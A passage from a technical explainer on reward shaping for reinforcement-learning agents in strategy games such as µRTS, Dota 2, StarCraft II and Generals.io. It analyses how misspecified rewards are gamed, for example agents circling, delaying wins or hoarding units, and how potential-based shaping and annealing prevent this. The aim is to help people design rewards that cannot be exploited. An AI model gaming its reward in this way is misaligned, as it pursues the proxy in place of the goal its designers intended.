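Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe an early case of the problem. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

The remedy is to charge the agent for riding away. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds this to the reward at every step:

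$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The potential can be any function of the state, such as the number of workers the agent owns. Over a game of $N$ steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The terms in between cancel because the step into a state adds $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ and the step out of it subtracts the same amount. If the potential is zero at the end of the game, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting position. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policies remain best.

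The order of all the other policies stays the same too, so the shaped reward is unhackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except rescaling all of it, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows something more about the game.

The proof assumes the opponent is a fixed part of the game. If both players are learning, the best play for each depends on what the other does. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, cites two proofs that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

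### A worker built, lost and rebuilt

Suppose the potential is the number of workers an agent owns, and the agent starts with one. It produces a second worker, loses one and produces a replacement, and then the game ends. The table treats each event as one step, uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and leaves out the reward for the game's result.

| Event | Workers owned | +1 per worker produced | Potential-based reward |
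|---|---|---|---|
| The agent produces a worker | 1 → 2 | +1 | +0.98 |
| The enemy kills a worker | 2 → 1 | 0 | −1.01 |
| The agent produces a replacement | 1 → 2 | +1 | +0.98 |
| The game ends, and the potential becomes 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Discounted total | | 1.98 | −1 |

If the agent had kept its second worker alive, it would not have needed a replacement, and its per-event reward would have totaled 1, about half what it got by losing a worker. If it had produced no workers, that total would have been 0. The potential-based total is −1 in all three cases.

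The rewards for individual steps still differ. Producing the replacement earns 0.98 immediately, so an agent that has never won a game still gets some encouragement to produce workers. A later penalty offsets this reward, either when the agent loses the workers or when the game ends.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The last line of the sum contains $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which depends on how the agent played. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no later step subtracts the potential added by the last one. The agent therefore keeps the final potential unless it is zero.

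In an RTS game, the agent could then increase its return by finishing with a large workforce. Suppose an agent with five workers can either win at once for a reward of 10 or spend 50 steps producing 15 more workers and then win. If it keeps the final potential, winning at once returns 10 and waiting returns about 13.2. If the final potential is zero, the returns are 5 and about 1.1, so winning at once is better.

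In a more extreme example from Grześ, an agent can finish in a state worth 100 or one worth nothing. If the worthless state has a potential of 1,000 and the valuable one has a potential of 10, the agent prefers the worthless state for any discount factor above about 0.1. The same problem arises in games that stop at a time limit, so a designer also has to set the potential to zero when a µRTS game ends in a draw at tick 2,000.

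The formula also needs its discount factor. Suppose a designer leaves it out and rewards the change in the number of workers, with the potential still dropping to zero at the end. An agent with 12 workers that can win for a reward of 10 gets a return of 10 − 12 = −2 if it wins now. If it waits one step and nothing changes on the board, the return rises to −1.98, because later rewards are discounted by 0.99 per step. The agent can therefore keep improving its return by putting off the win. With the discount factor in the formula, holding 12 workers for a step gives a reward of −0.12, so waiting lowers the return to −2.10.

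### Why the agent still needs a reward for winning

If potential-based shaping is the only reward, no play is best. The shaping rewards cancel out by the end of the game, so every policy has the same return, whether it wins, loses or does nothing.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a related weakness. If an agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal, and the final potential is zero, then every failed game has the same return, no matter how close the agent came to the goal. The paper deliberately keeps nonzero final potentials, giving up the guarantee to get a stronger effect on learning speed.

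The StarCraft II agents trained on the Blizzard score weren't rewarded for winning either, but they kept their score when the game ended, so they still had an incentive to own more buildings and workers.

### The best policy and the policy that training finds

Potential-based shaping is meant to change how an agent learns. Some methods learn Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state. For these methods, Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping that starts with the potential added to its Q-values.

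The potential is therefore like a first guess at how good each state is, and the agent corrects that guess through experience. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if the guess were perfect, and suggests choosing a potential close to the best return available from each state. A plain worker count is a poor guess, because a player with 20 workers is not four times as likely to win as a player with five. A potential that rises for the first few workers and then levels off would probably guide the agent better, and the guarantee would still hold.

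PPO agents have a similar difficulty, although they don't start from a table of Q-values, because the reward for a new worker comes at once and the final deduction may be hundreds of steps away. Until the value network learns to predict the deduction, the agent learns much as it would from an ordinary reward for workers. The deduction can also make the reward for winning negative. If a win is worth 10 and a loss −10, an agent with 12 workers receives −2 when it wins and −22 when it loses, but an agent that has rarely finished a game may not have learned the difference.

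The agent software can also break the guarantee. In the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that the classical result covers a potential that stays fixed during training. Bahrpeyma also examines when such guarantees hold under common features of modern training, including reward rescaling and value networks that learn from their own predictions.

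Generals.io gives some evidence of how much the learned policy can depend on the potential. In this game, two players spread across a grid and try to capture each other's general. The nearest thing to a production building is a castle. Capturing one uses up more than 40 army units, and the castle then produces new ones.

Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, describes how the 2025 agent first imitated human games and then played against copies of itself. When its only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the agent always became extremely aggressive, and players who knew how to defend could beat it. Straka then added a potential that compared the agent's land, army and castles with the opponent's. Each part was the logarithm of a ratio, so having twice the opponent's army raised the potential as much as having half lowered it.

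Every agent trained with the potential comfortably beat the agent without it, expanded more effectively and sometimes captured a castle. But changing the weights on land, army and castles produced one agent that expanded more aggressively, another that hoarded army units and a third that concentrated on castles. All these rewards had the same best policies, so the differences came from how far each agent's training had progressed and which strategies it had learned. A potential can therefore still lead to an agent that hoards units, even though hoarding isn't the best way to earn the reward.

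Straka dropped reward shaping for the 2026 agent. A new simulator ran about 50 million steps per second, up from about 3,500, so training included enough wins for the agent to learn from game results alone. The agent won 199 of 269 games against the two highest-ranked human players.

The evidence conflicts on whether shaping would have helped this agent. Straka reports that shaped agents improved more slowly in one comparison and later became unstable. But in the comparison described earlier, from the paper on the same project, the shaped runs were still ahead after 48 hours. Straka's explanation is that shaping pushes an agent toward worse play when it isn't fully aligned with winning. If the shaping in Straka's comparison was potential-based and ended at zero, it could have done this only by disrupting learning.

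Potential-based shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward. Straka used a discount factor of 1 because, with a lower one, a losing agent stalls to delay the −1 and a winning agent takes unnecessary risks to get the +1 sooner. Adding potential-based shaping would not correct either behavior.

### Counting the opponent's gains

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, used a looser scheme. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes collect gold and experience and try to destroy each other's main building. Players don't construct buildings, so the agents earned rewards for destroying them. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner and colleagues (2019) say they modeled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but that its guarantees do not apply.

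The rewards were per-event or proportional to an amount gained. A hero earned a reward for collecting gold, for example, and kept that reward after spending or losing the gold. To correct for double counting, the designers attached a penalty of 0.6 to killing an enemy hero, because the gold and experience from the kill already brought a large reward.

Berner and colleagues then made two changes to these rewards. First, they subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss. Second, they multiplied every reward except the one for the result by

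$$0.6^{\,T/10}$$

where $T$ is the number of minutes since the game began. The table shows some of the rewards at the start and after 30 minutes, before the subtraction.

| Event | At the start | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | 1.30 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | 0.49 to 0.97 |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | 0.04 |
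| Losing a hero | −1 | −0.22 |

Subtracting the opponent's reward removes the incentive for two equal players to build up their economies in peace. If each earns 0.2 per step, both receive zero after the subtraction. It also gives an agent a reason to disrupt its opponent's production. But it does little to stop an agent from delaying a win, because that agent is usually far ahead. Suppose a µRTS agent earns 0.3 per step while its opponent, down to its last worker, earns 0.05. The difference is 0.25, still above the 0.1 that makes waiting worthwhile under the 2021 weights.

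Reducing the rewards over time does more to discourage waiting, although Berner and colleagues did it for another reason. Heroes become much stronger during a game and earn far more reward near the end, so without the reduction, training would have concentrated on the late game at the expense of the opening.

In the paper's baseline runs, the discount factor gave the agents a horizon of 180 seconds, at which a win worth 5 points loses about 0.028 points for each second of delay. Counting only gold and the result, delaying a win at the start of a game would break even if the heroes gained about 280 gold per minute more than their opponents. After 30 minutes, they would need to gain about 1,290 more per minute.

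This protection depends on how fast income grows. If a player's income more than doubles every ten minutes, its scaled reward still rises, because 0.6 times 2 is more than 1. The reduction also doesn't help with an agent that could win in the first few minutes. It also requires the agent to know the time. OpenAI Five's agents could see how long the game had lasted, but the µRTS agents of 2021 had no clock, so they couldn't have known whether a worker was worth a full point or a tenth of one.

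Berner and colleagues also trained an agent rewarded only for the game's result. It learned far more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a scripted bot and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. It was weaker in the opening and learned to coordinate fights later in the game. This experiment removed all the intermediate rewards and also lengthened the horizon to an hour, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction or the reduction over time.

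### Rewarding a share instead of a total

CodeCraft, a small RTS game in which players harvest minerals, produce drones and try to eliminate the enemy's drones, has a reward that deals with delay more directly. Winter, in *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the cost of each player's surviving drones, with an adjustment for damage. The agent's reward at each step is the change in

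$$\frac{2\,S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{own}} + S_{\text{enemy}}} - 1$$

where each $S$ is one player's total. This number is 0 when the players are equal, 1 when the enemy has nothing left and −1 when the agent has nothing left. The agent also gets +2 for eliminating the enemy.

Suppose an agent owns nine times as much as its enemy, which puts the number at 0.8. Doubling its forces raises the number by less than 0.1, while destroying the enemy raises it by 0.2 and also earns the +2. Winning gives the agent everything it could gain by producing more, and gives it sooner, so an agent that can win for certain at once never earns more by waiting.

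This reward lacks the general guarantee of potential-based shaping because it omits the discount factor and does not end at zero. It works because its final value matches the result when one side is eliminated. If the game stops before then, the agent keeps whatever share it has. The reward also values drones by price, so one that is useless against a particular enemy counts as much as a useful one with the same price.

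The agents' behavior fits this analysis. Winter reports that they attacked relentlessly and, once far ahead, quickly destroyed the remaining enemies. They rarely invested in their economies, either because training failed to find such strategies or because such strategies are unlikely to succeed in the game.

Some agents still produced too much. In one experiment, where the value network no longer received information about drones hidden from the agent, three of the eight runs ran out of memory. Winter explains that these agents played very badly and accumulated unusually many drones. The reward didn't make it better to delay a win, so the overproduction looks like weak play.

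Winter also trained agents with only the +2 for winning. They learned to play, but less well than agents with the full reward. The comparison slightly favors the full reward, because Winter had tuned the training settings for it and scored unfinished games by each player's share of drones. But most games ended in elimination and counted as wins or losses.

### Removing the option to build more

A designer can also limit production directly. ITNEXT's *Refine Your Sparse PySC2 Agent*, a tutorial on StarCraft II agents, removes the option to build a supply depot once the agent has two, and does the same for barracks. The agent already learned from sparse rewards, so these limits were meant to stop it from wasting time on actions with no effect, not to prevent reward gaming.

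The agent's win rate rose from around 25% to 71% after 1,965 games. At the same time, the tutorial also began showing the agent where its own units were and skipping updates when an action didn't change the state, so we can't tell how much removing the actions helped.

If an agent earns rewards for production, a cap prevents it from filling the map with barracks but not from using the ones it has. In the earlier µRTS example, the reward for two barracks was just enough to offset the delay of a win. With a cap of two, the agent could still earn that much, and rewards from harvesting would then make delaying the win score higher than winning sooner.

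A cap on the number owned also lets the agent keep earning reward by losing and rebuilding. When an enemy destroys one of two barracks, the agent can build another and collect the per-event reward again. An agent facing Droplet could keep replacing its first barracks without ever reaching the cap.

Unlike shaping, a cap can rule out good play. A player with a large income might need a third barracks to spend it, and an agent can't learn to build one if the cap removes that option. The designer could instead reward only the first two barracks the agent ever builds. This would remove the extra reward for rebuilding but leave the agent free to build more barracks when they help it win. The agent might still gain by delaying a win to collect the last of these rewards, but only for a limited time.

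### If a language model writes the reward

Designers can also use a language model to write the reward function. Bahrpeyma's twelve families of methods include shaping driven by foundation models, which are large general-purpose models of this kind. A reward of "+1 for each barracks" creates the same incentive whether a model or a person writes it.

It would be safer to have the model provide a potential and the training program calculate the reward from it. Even if the model greatly overvalued barracks, building them would not become better than winning, as long as the potential stayed fixed and dropped to zero at the end. A bad potential could still slow the agent down or steer it toward a poor strategy. If the model revises the potential during training, the original theorem no longer applies, although Grześ notes that changing potentials can work under fairly mild conditions.

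## Can an agent start with shaped rewards and end by playing to win?

Yes, a designer can reward an agent for harvesting and producing until it starts to win, and then reward it only for winning. Agents trained this way have won the µRTS competition and beaten the champion program of another strategy game. But habits from the early rewards can persist, and an agent may stop improving if the designer removes those rewards too soon. Few experiments change only the timing of the rewards, so it is often unclear how much the timing helped.

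### Two agents that share their games

Action guidance, the method that Huang and Ontañón compared with the shaped reward in their three small µRTS tasks, trains two agents at once. The main agent learns only from the sparse reward, and the auxiliary agent learns only from the shaped reward. Both learn from the same games:

1. At each step, the program lets the auxiliary agent choose the action with probability ε. Otherwise the main agent chooses.
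2. After each batch of play, the program trains both agents on all of it, using the sparse reward for the main agent and the shaped reward for the auxiliary agent.
3. The probability ε stays at 0.95 for a set period and then falls in a straight line, usually to zero.

At first the main agent makes only one choice in 20, but it still learns from the combat units and wins that result from the auxiliary agent's choices. As ε falls, the main agent has to build combat units and win by itself.

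Learning from another agent's choices requires a correction. Suppose the auxiliary agent harvests with probability 0.8 in some state where the main agent would do so with probability 0.4. Harvesting then turns up twice as often as it would in the main agent's own games, so it should count half as much. The importance ratio gives this weight:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

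Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_b$ is the policy that chose the action. An exact correction for a whole game multiplies the ratios of all its actions. The product can become very large or nearly zero, so a few games would dominate the training. For example, a hundred ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 13,800, and a hundred ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003.

Huang and Ontañón therefore weight each action by its own ratio and clip it as PPO does. For each action, training maximises

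$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 0.9, 1.1)\,A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ estimates how much better the action turned out than usual. If the action was good, training stops making it more probable once the ratio passes 1.1. If it was bad, training stops making it less probable once the ratio falls below 0.9.

This keeps the updates small, but the correction is incomplete. It accounts for how often the auxiliary agent chooses an action, but not for what that agent does afterwards. For example, if the main agent builds an early barracks while ε is 0.95, the auxiliary agent makes most of the later choices. It may keep harvesting and leave the barracks idle, which makes building it look like a mistake.

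### How long to keep the guidance

Huang and Ontañón tried three schedules, with and without Positive Learning Optimization (PLO), which skips an agent's update when a batch contains no reward for that agent. They suspected that too many updates on unrewarded play made the main agent settle on a policy too early.

The table gives average scores over ten runs and an estimate of the share of all actions that the auxiliary agent chose, assuming training lasted 10 million steps.

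| | Short | Long | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with ε at 0.95 | 0.8 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Steps while ε falls | 1 million | 7 million | 2 million |
| Final ε | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Actions chosen by the auxiliary agent | 12% | 52% | 64% |
| Combat units produced, without PLO | 2.95 | 8.31 | 9.67 |
| Combat units produced, with PLO | 9.48 | 6.96 | 9.36 |
| Result in DefeatRandomEnemy, without PLO | −0.06 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
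| Result in DefeatRandomEnemy, with PLO | −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

With PLO, agents on the short schedule learned to harvest and produce combat units at the same time. Their scores dropped between 1 and 2 million steps, when they gave up the auxiliary agent's strategy of harvesting everything first and began producing a unit as early as possible. The scores then recovered.

The same schedule failed in DefeatRandomEnemy. The agents stopped receiving guidance after 1.8 million steps, apparently before they had learned to win, and they did no better than agents trained on the sparse reward from the start.

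The long schedule did best in that task, and Huang and Ontañón report that the agents almost always learned a worker rush there. In ProduceCombatUnits, however, agents on this schedule kept the auxiliary agent's habit of harvesting everything first, the bias that action guidance was meant to avoid.

The mixed schedule did fairly well in every task. However, the auxiliary agent still chose half the actions at the end, so the schedule's scores reflect both agents' play and don't show how the main agent would play alone.

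These comparisons isolate the effect of the schedule better than most, because the rewards, networks and learning algorithm stayed the same. They don't separate the effect of the first period from that of the second, since the short schedule shortened both.

Huang and Ontañón call the results for PLO inconclusive. On the short schedule, it raised the average from 2.95 combat units to 9.48. The 2.95 average had a spread of 4.48, which is what one would expect if three of the ten runs learned to produce nearly ten units and the rest produced none. On the long schedule, the average fell from 8.31 to 6.96, but a few failed runs could account for that. PLO also did not help agents trained on the sparse reward without guidance.

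### Phasing out the intermediate rewards

Annealing needs only one agent. The designer changes the reward weights gradually, usually until only the result counts.

Phasing out the shaped rewards removes the incentive to delay a win described earlier. Under the 2021 µRTS weights, an agent that earns 0.3 per step gains by waiting, because the break-even income is 0.1. Suppose the designer keeps the reward for winning at 10 and multiplies all the other rewards by a weight $w$ that falls from 1 to 0. The agent then gains by waiting only while $0.3w > 0.1$, so the incentive ends when $w$ reaches one third. If $w$ falls steadily over 60 million steps, that happens after 40 million. The agent needs to be winning some of its games by then, or it will soon have almost no reward to learn from.

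Goodfriend (2024), in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*, used annealing to train RAISocketAI, the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win the µRTS competition. It learned from three rewards:

- a shaped reward like the one from 2021, except that units which take longer to produce earn more
- a reward for winning or losing
- a reward based on the difference in cost between the two players' units

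The network predicted the return from each reward separately. Goodfriend then combined the three learning signals using weights that changed over the first 300 million steps.

| Training steps | Shaped reward | Win or loss | Unit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 90 million | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 150 to 180 million | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 240 to 300 million | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Between these periods, the weights moved in a straight line. The shaped reward was gone halfway through training.

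Keeping the rewards separate also let Goodfriend discount them differently, with a factor of 0.99 for the shaped reward and 0.999 for the other two. The agent could therefore learn from distant wins without giving more weight to distant rewards for producing workers.

After this training, mostly against itself and earlier versions of itself, the agent won 91% of games against the bots that Huang and colleagues had used. But it beat CoacAI only 20% of the time, even though nearly all of its reward had come from the game's result for the last 60 million steps. Goodfriend then trained it for three more rounds, against CoacAI and later also against Mayari, the 2021 competition winner. It finished with about 90% wins against each, and 98% overall. The reward schedule alone hadn't produced an agent that could reliably beat CoacAI, and experience against strong opponents probably accounted for much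 of the improvement.

Goodfriend brought the shaped reward back when training a separate version of the agent for each of three maps, two of which the original agent had not trained on. Goodfriend first rewarded only the result of the game, then raised the shaped reward's weight to 0.4, and finally returned to rewarding almost nothing but the result. Each new agent won more than 90% of its games on its map. On one of those maps, the original agent had won less than 10%.

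In the 2023 competition, RAISocketAI had a win rate of 72%, the highest of the 11 submitted agents. Two of the organizers' baseline bots, which were ineligible to win, had higher overall win rates, but RAISocketAI won most of its games against both.

It did badly on the largest map, 64×64 cells, where games last much longer. In Goodfriend's own tests on that map, it beat a worker-rush bot but lost every game to the other three opponents. The agents for large maps were also trained first on shaped rewards and then on the result, but with smaller networks and fewer training steps, so the reward schedule may not have caused the losses.

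The success on smaller maps doesn't show that the schedule helped either, because Goodfriend also changed the network, the maps and the opponents, and lowered the learning rate and the bonus for random exploration during annealing. Goodfriend reports no run that repeated the training with the shaped reward left in place, which would test the schedule directly.

### What Lux AI adds

The best comparison comes from Lux AI, a programming competition with its own strategy game. In the first season's game, two teams of workers gather resources, turn them into fuel and build city tiles, which can produce more workers. The team with more city tiles after 360 turns wins. At night, every city tile burns fuel, and a city that runs out disappears with all its tiles.

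An agent can therefore lose by building too many tiles, even though tiles decide the game. Building a tile takes 100 units of resources. A tile that stands alone burns 230 fuel each night, more than twice what 100 units of wood would supply.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition*, trained an agent in three phases. The first rewarded it for producing workers, building city tiles, collecting fuel and doing research. The second rewarded it only at the end of the game, by the square root of its lead in city tiles, or penalized it by the square root of its deficit. The third gave +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

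Early in training, the agent's workers often built more tiles than they could fuel, and large cities collapsed. Chen and colleagues attribute this to poor coordination. The first-phase reward could have contributed, because it gave the agent credit for each new tile and no penalty for losing one. As training continued, more tiles survived, and the agent eventually learned to store fuel until about turn 240 and then build as many tiles as it could before the game ended.

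The second-phase reward still isn't quite right, because it is higher for a large lead than for a small one. Suppose the agent can either win by one tile for certain or take a gamble with a 60% chance of winning by 100 tiles and a 40% chance of losing by one. In the second phase, the certain win earns a reward of 1 and the gamble averages 5.6. In the third phase, the certain win still earns 1, but the gamble averages only 0.2.

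Chen and colleagues tested five versions of the training on small maps, against the program that had won the competition.

| Rewards used in training | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 0% |
| Intermediate rewards only | 50% |
| Intermediate rewards, then win or loss | 70% |
| Intermediate rewards, then lead in tiles | 85% |
| All three in order | Over 90% |

The agent trained only on intermediate rewards had stopped improving at about 50%, so the later gains probably didn't come from more training alone. But moving to the second or third phase also raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 1 and changed how far back the algorithm carried credit for a reward, so some of the gains may come from a longer horizon.

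The last two phases used the same settings, which makes them easier to compare. Adding the win-or-loss phase at the end raised the win rate from about 85% to over 90%. Leaving out the middle phase lowered it to about 70%, even with longer training. Switching abruptly from intermediate rewards to a win-or-loss reward can therefore work, but a reward in between helped here.

Goodfriend's agent for the second season is a weaker test. In this game, robots gather ice and ore, factories turn them into water and metal, and the player with the most lichen wins. According to *Lux AI Season 2 Training* (2023), the agent was at first rewarded for ice, water, ore and metal and penalized for losing a factory. Over 20 million steps, the reward shifted linearly to the game result and lichen growth. The agent also trained against itself and past versions, with illegal actions masked out.

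The development log, *LUX follow-up rl-algo-impls v0.0.13* (2023), gives reason to doubt that the schedule was decisive. The first later run to reproduce an agent that survived a full game had a bug that kept the reward weights from changing. According to the log, a similar bug caused another run to fail. Several other versions got stuck in games of about 300 steps.

In the log, Goodfriend instead attributes the eventual breakthrough to stopping robots from taking so much water from a factory that it died at once. The robots then had time to explore and collect resources. An extra reward for clearing rubble from ice and ore made no measurable difference.

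### Easier games instead of extra rewards

A designer can also make early wins more common while still rewarding only wins. Leenders and colleagues wrote in 2026 that µRTS agents often need intermediate rewards to start learning. That same year, researchers trained an agent without intermediate rewards to play one-on-one Generals.io.

The agent in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) still used shaped rewards. The paper describes building the agent in stages, and potential-based shaping was the only addition at one stage, so the 71.9% win rate reported earlier is a fairly direct measure of the shaping's effect. But the shaping stayed in place, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if it were removed later.

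*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports that training the 2026 agent on full-size games with only a reward for the result did not work, because an untrained agent rarely captured the opposing general. The researchers first placed the generals 2 to 6 cells apart. Each time the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random opponent, they increased the distance, until the generals were 17 to 28 cells apart.

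The agent then ranked first in ten consecutive weekly standings against human players and other bots. It was never rewarded for land, army or castles, so it did not have to unlearn pursuing them for their own sake. This approach needs an easier version of the game that teaches the right skills. In µRTS, placing the bases close together might mainly teach worker rushes, which may not prepare an agent for a larger map.

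### Copying players, then playing to win

An agent can also start with imitation instead of shaped rewards. After the competition, Goodfriend trained an agent to copy Mayari's play in games against several bots, including Mayari itself, and then improved it using PPO with rewards based only on wins and losses. The agent won 71% of its test games after the imitation stage and 88% after PPO, which matched RAISocketAI's average.

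Changing the reward didn't improve the agent's results in every matchup. On one 16×16 map, the agent went from winning every game against a light-unit rush bot to losing every game. On the largest map, it beat Mayari in 40% of games after copying but only 5% after PPO. An agent rewarded for the right goal can still get worse at some games if it learns poorly from them.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, combined imitation with a reward for following human strategies. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to predict the actions in 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). This training alone placed it above 84% of ranked human players.

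It then learned by playing other agents, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. These rewards were not discounted over time, so the agent gained nothing by winning sooner or losing later.

In some training games, the program also picked a human game at random and rewarded the agent for playing similarly. It compared the first 20 buildings and units each player built by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. Suppose the human's list begins worker, supply depot, barracks, marine. If the agent builds a second barracks instead of the marine, the distance is one. If it then adds a third barracks before returning to the human's order, the distance grows again.

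An agent rewarded for each barracks would get more reward for building a third, but here it would get less. The target also changes from game to game, so the agent can't always favor the same building.

A second reward compared lists of the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared at any point in the two games. Each difference reduced the reward, so an agent would lose reward for skipping a type of unit the human had used. If the lists record only whether something appeared, a tenth barracks would not change this reward when the human had built at least one. In that case, neither reward would limit or encourage extra production late in the game.

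These rewards had a different purpose, which was to keep an agent from giving up on new strategies. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so it will return to ground units. A reward for following a human who used air units gives it a reason to keep trying until it can use them well.

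Following a human's plan can also be a mistake, such as when the opponent has prepared a counter to it. So each of the two rewards was active only 25% of the time, and some agents trained without a target. In its online games against people, AlphaStar chose its own strategy.

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of human data helped, in a smaller experiment with one map and one race.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
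|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Copying only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

The agent without human data rated below the game's very easy built-in bot, at 418. Most of the improvement came from copying people and penalizing the agent for drifting from their play. The human strategies added 140 points, but the agent both saw the target strategy and received a reward for following it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the reward's effect.

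*TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a later StarCraft II agent that used the same build-order reward but compared the rest of its production with the human's using the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each quantity. Applied to unit counts, this penalizes an agent for making more units than the human did as well as for making fewer. Some of the agents trained to find weaknesses in the others were rewarded only for winning, and they too had first learned from human games.
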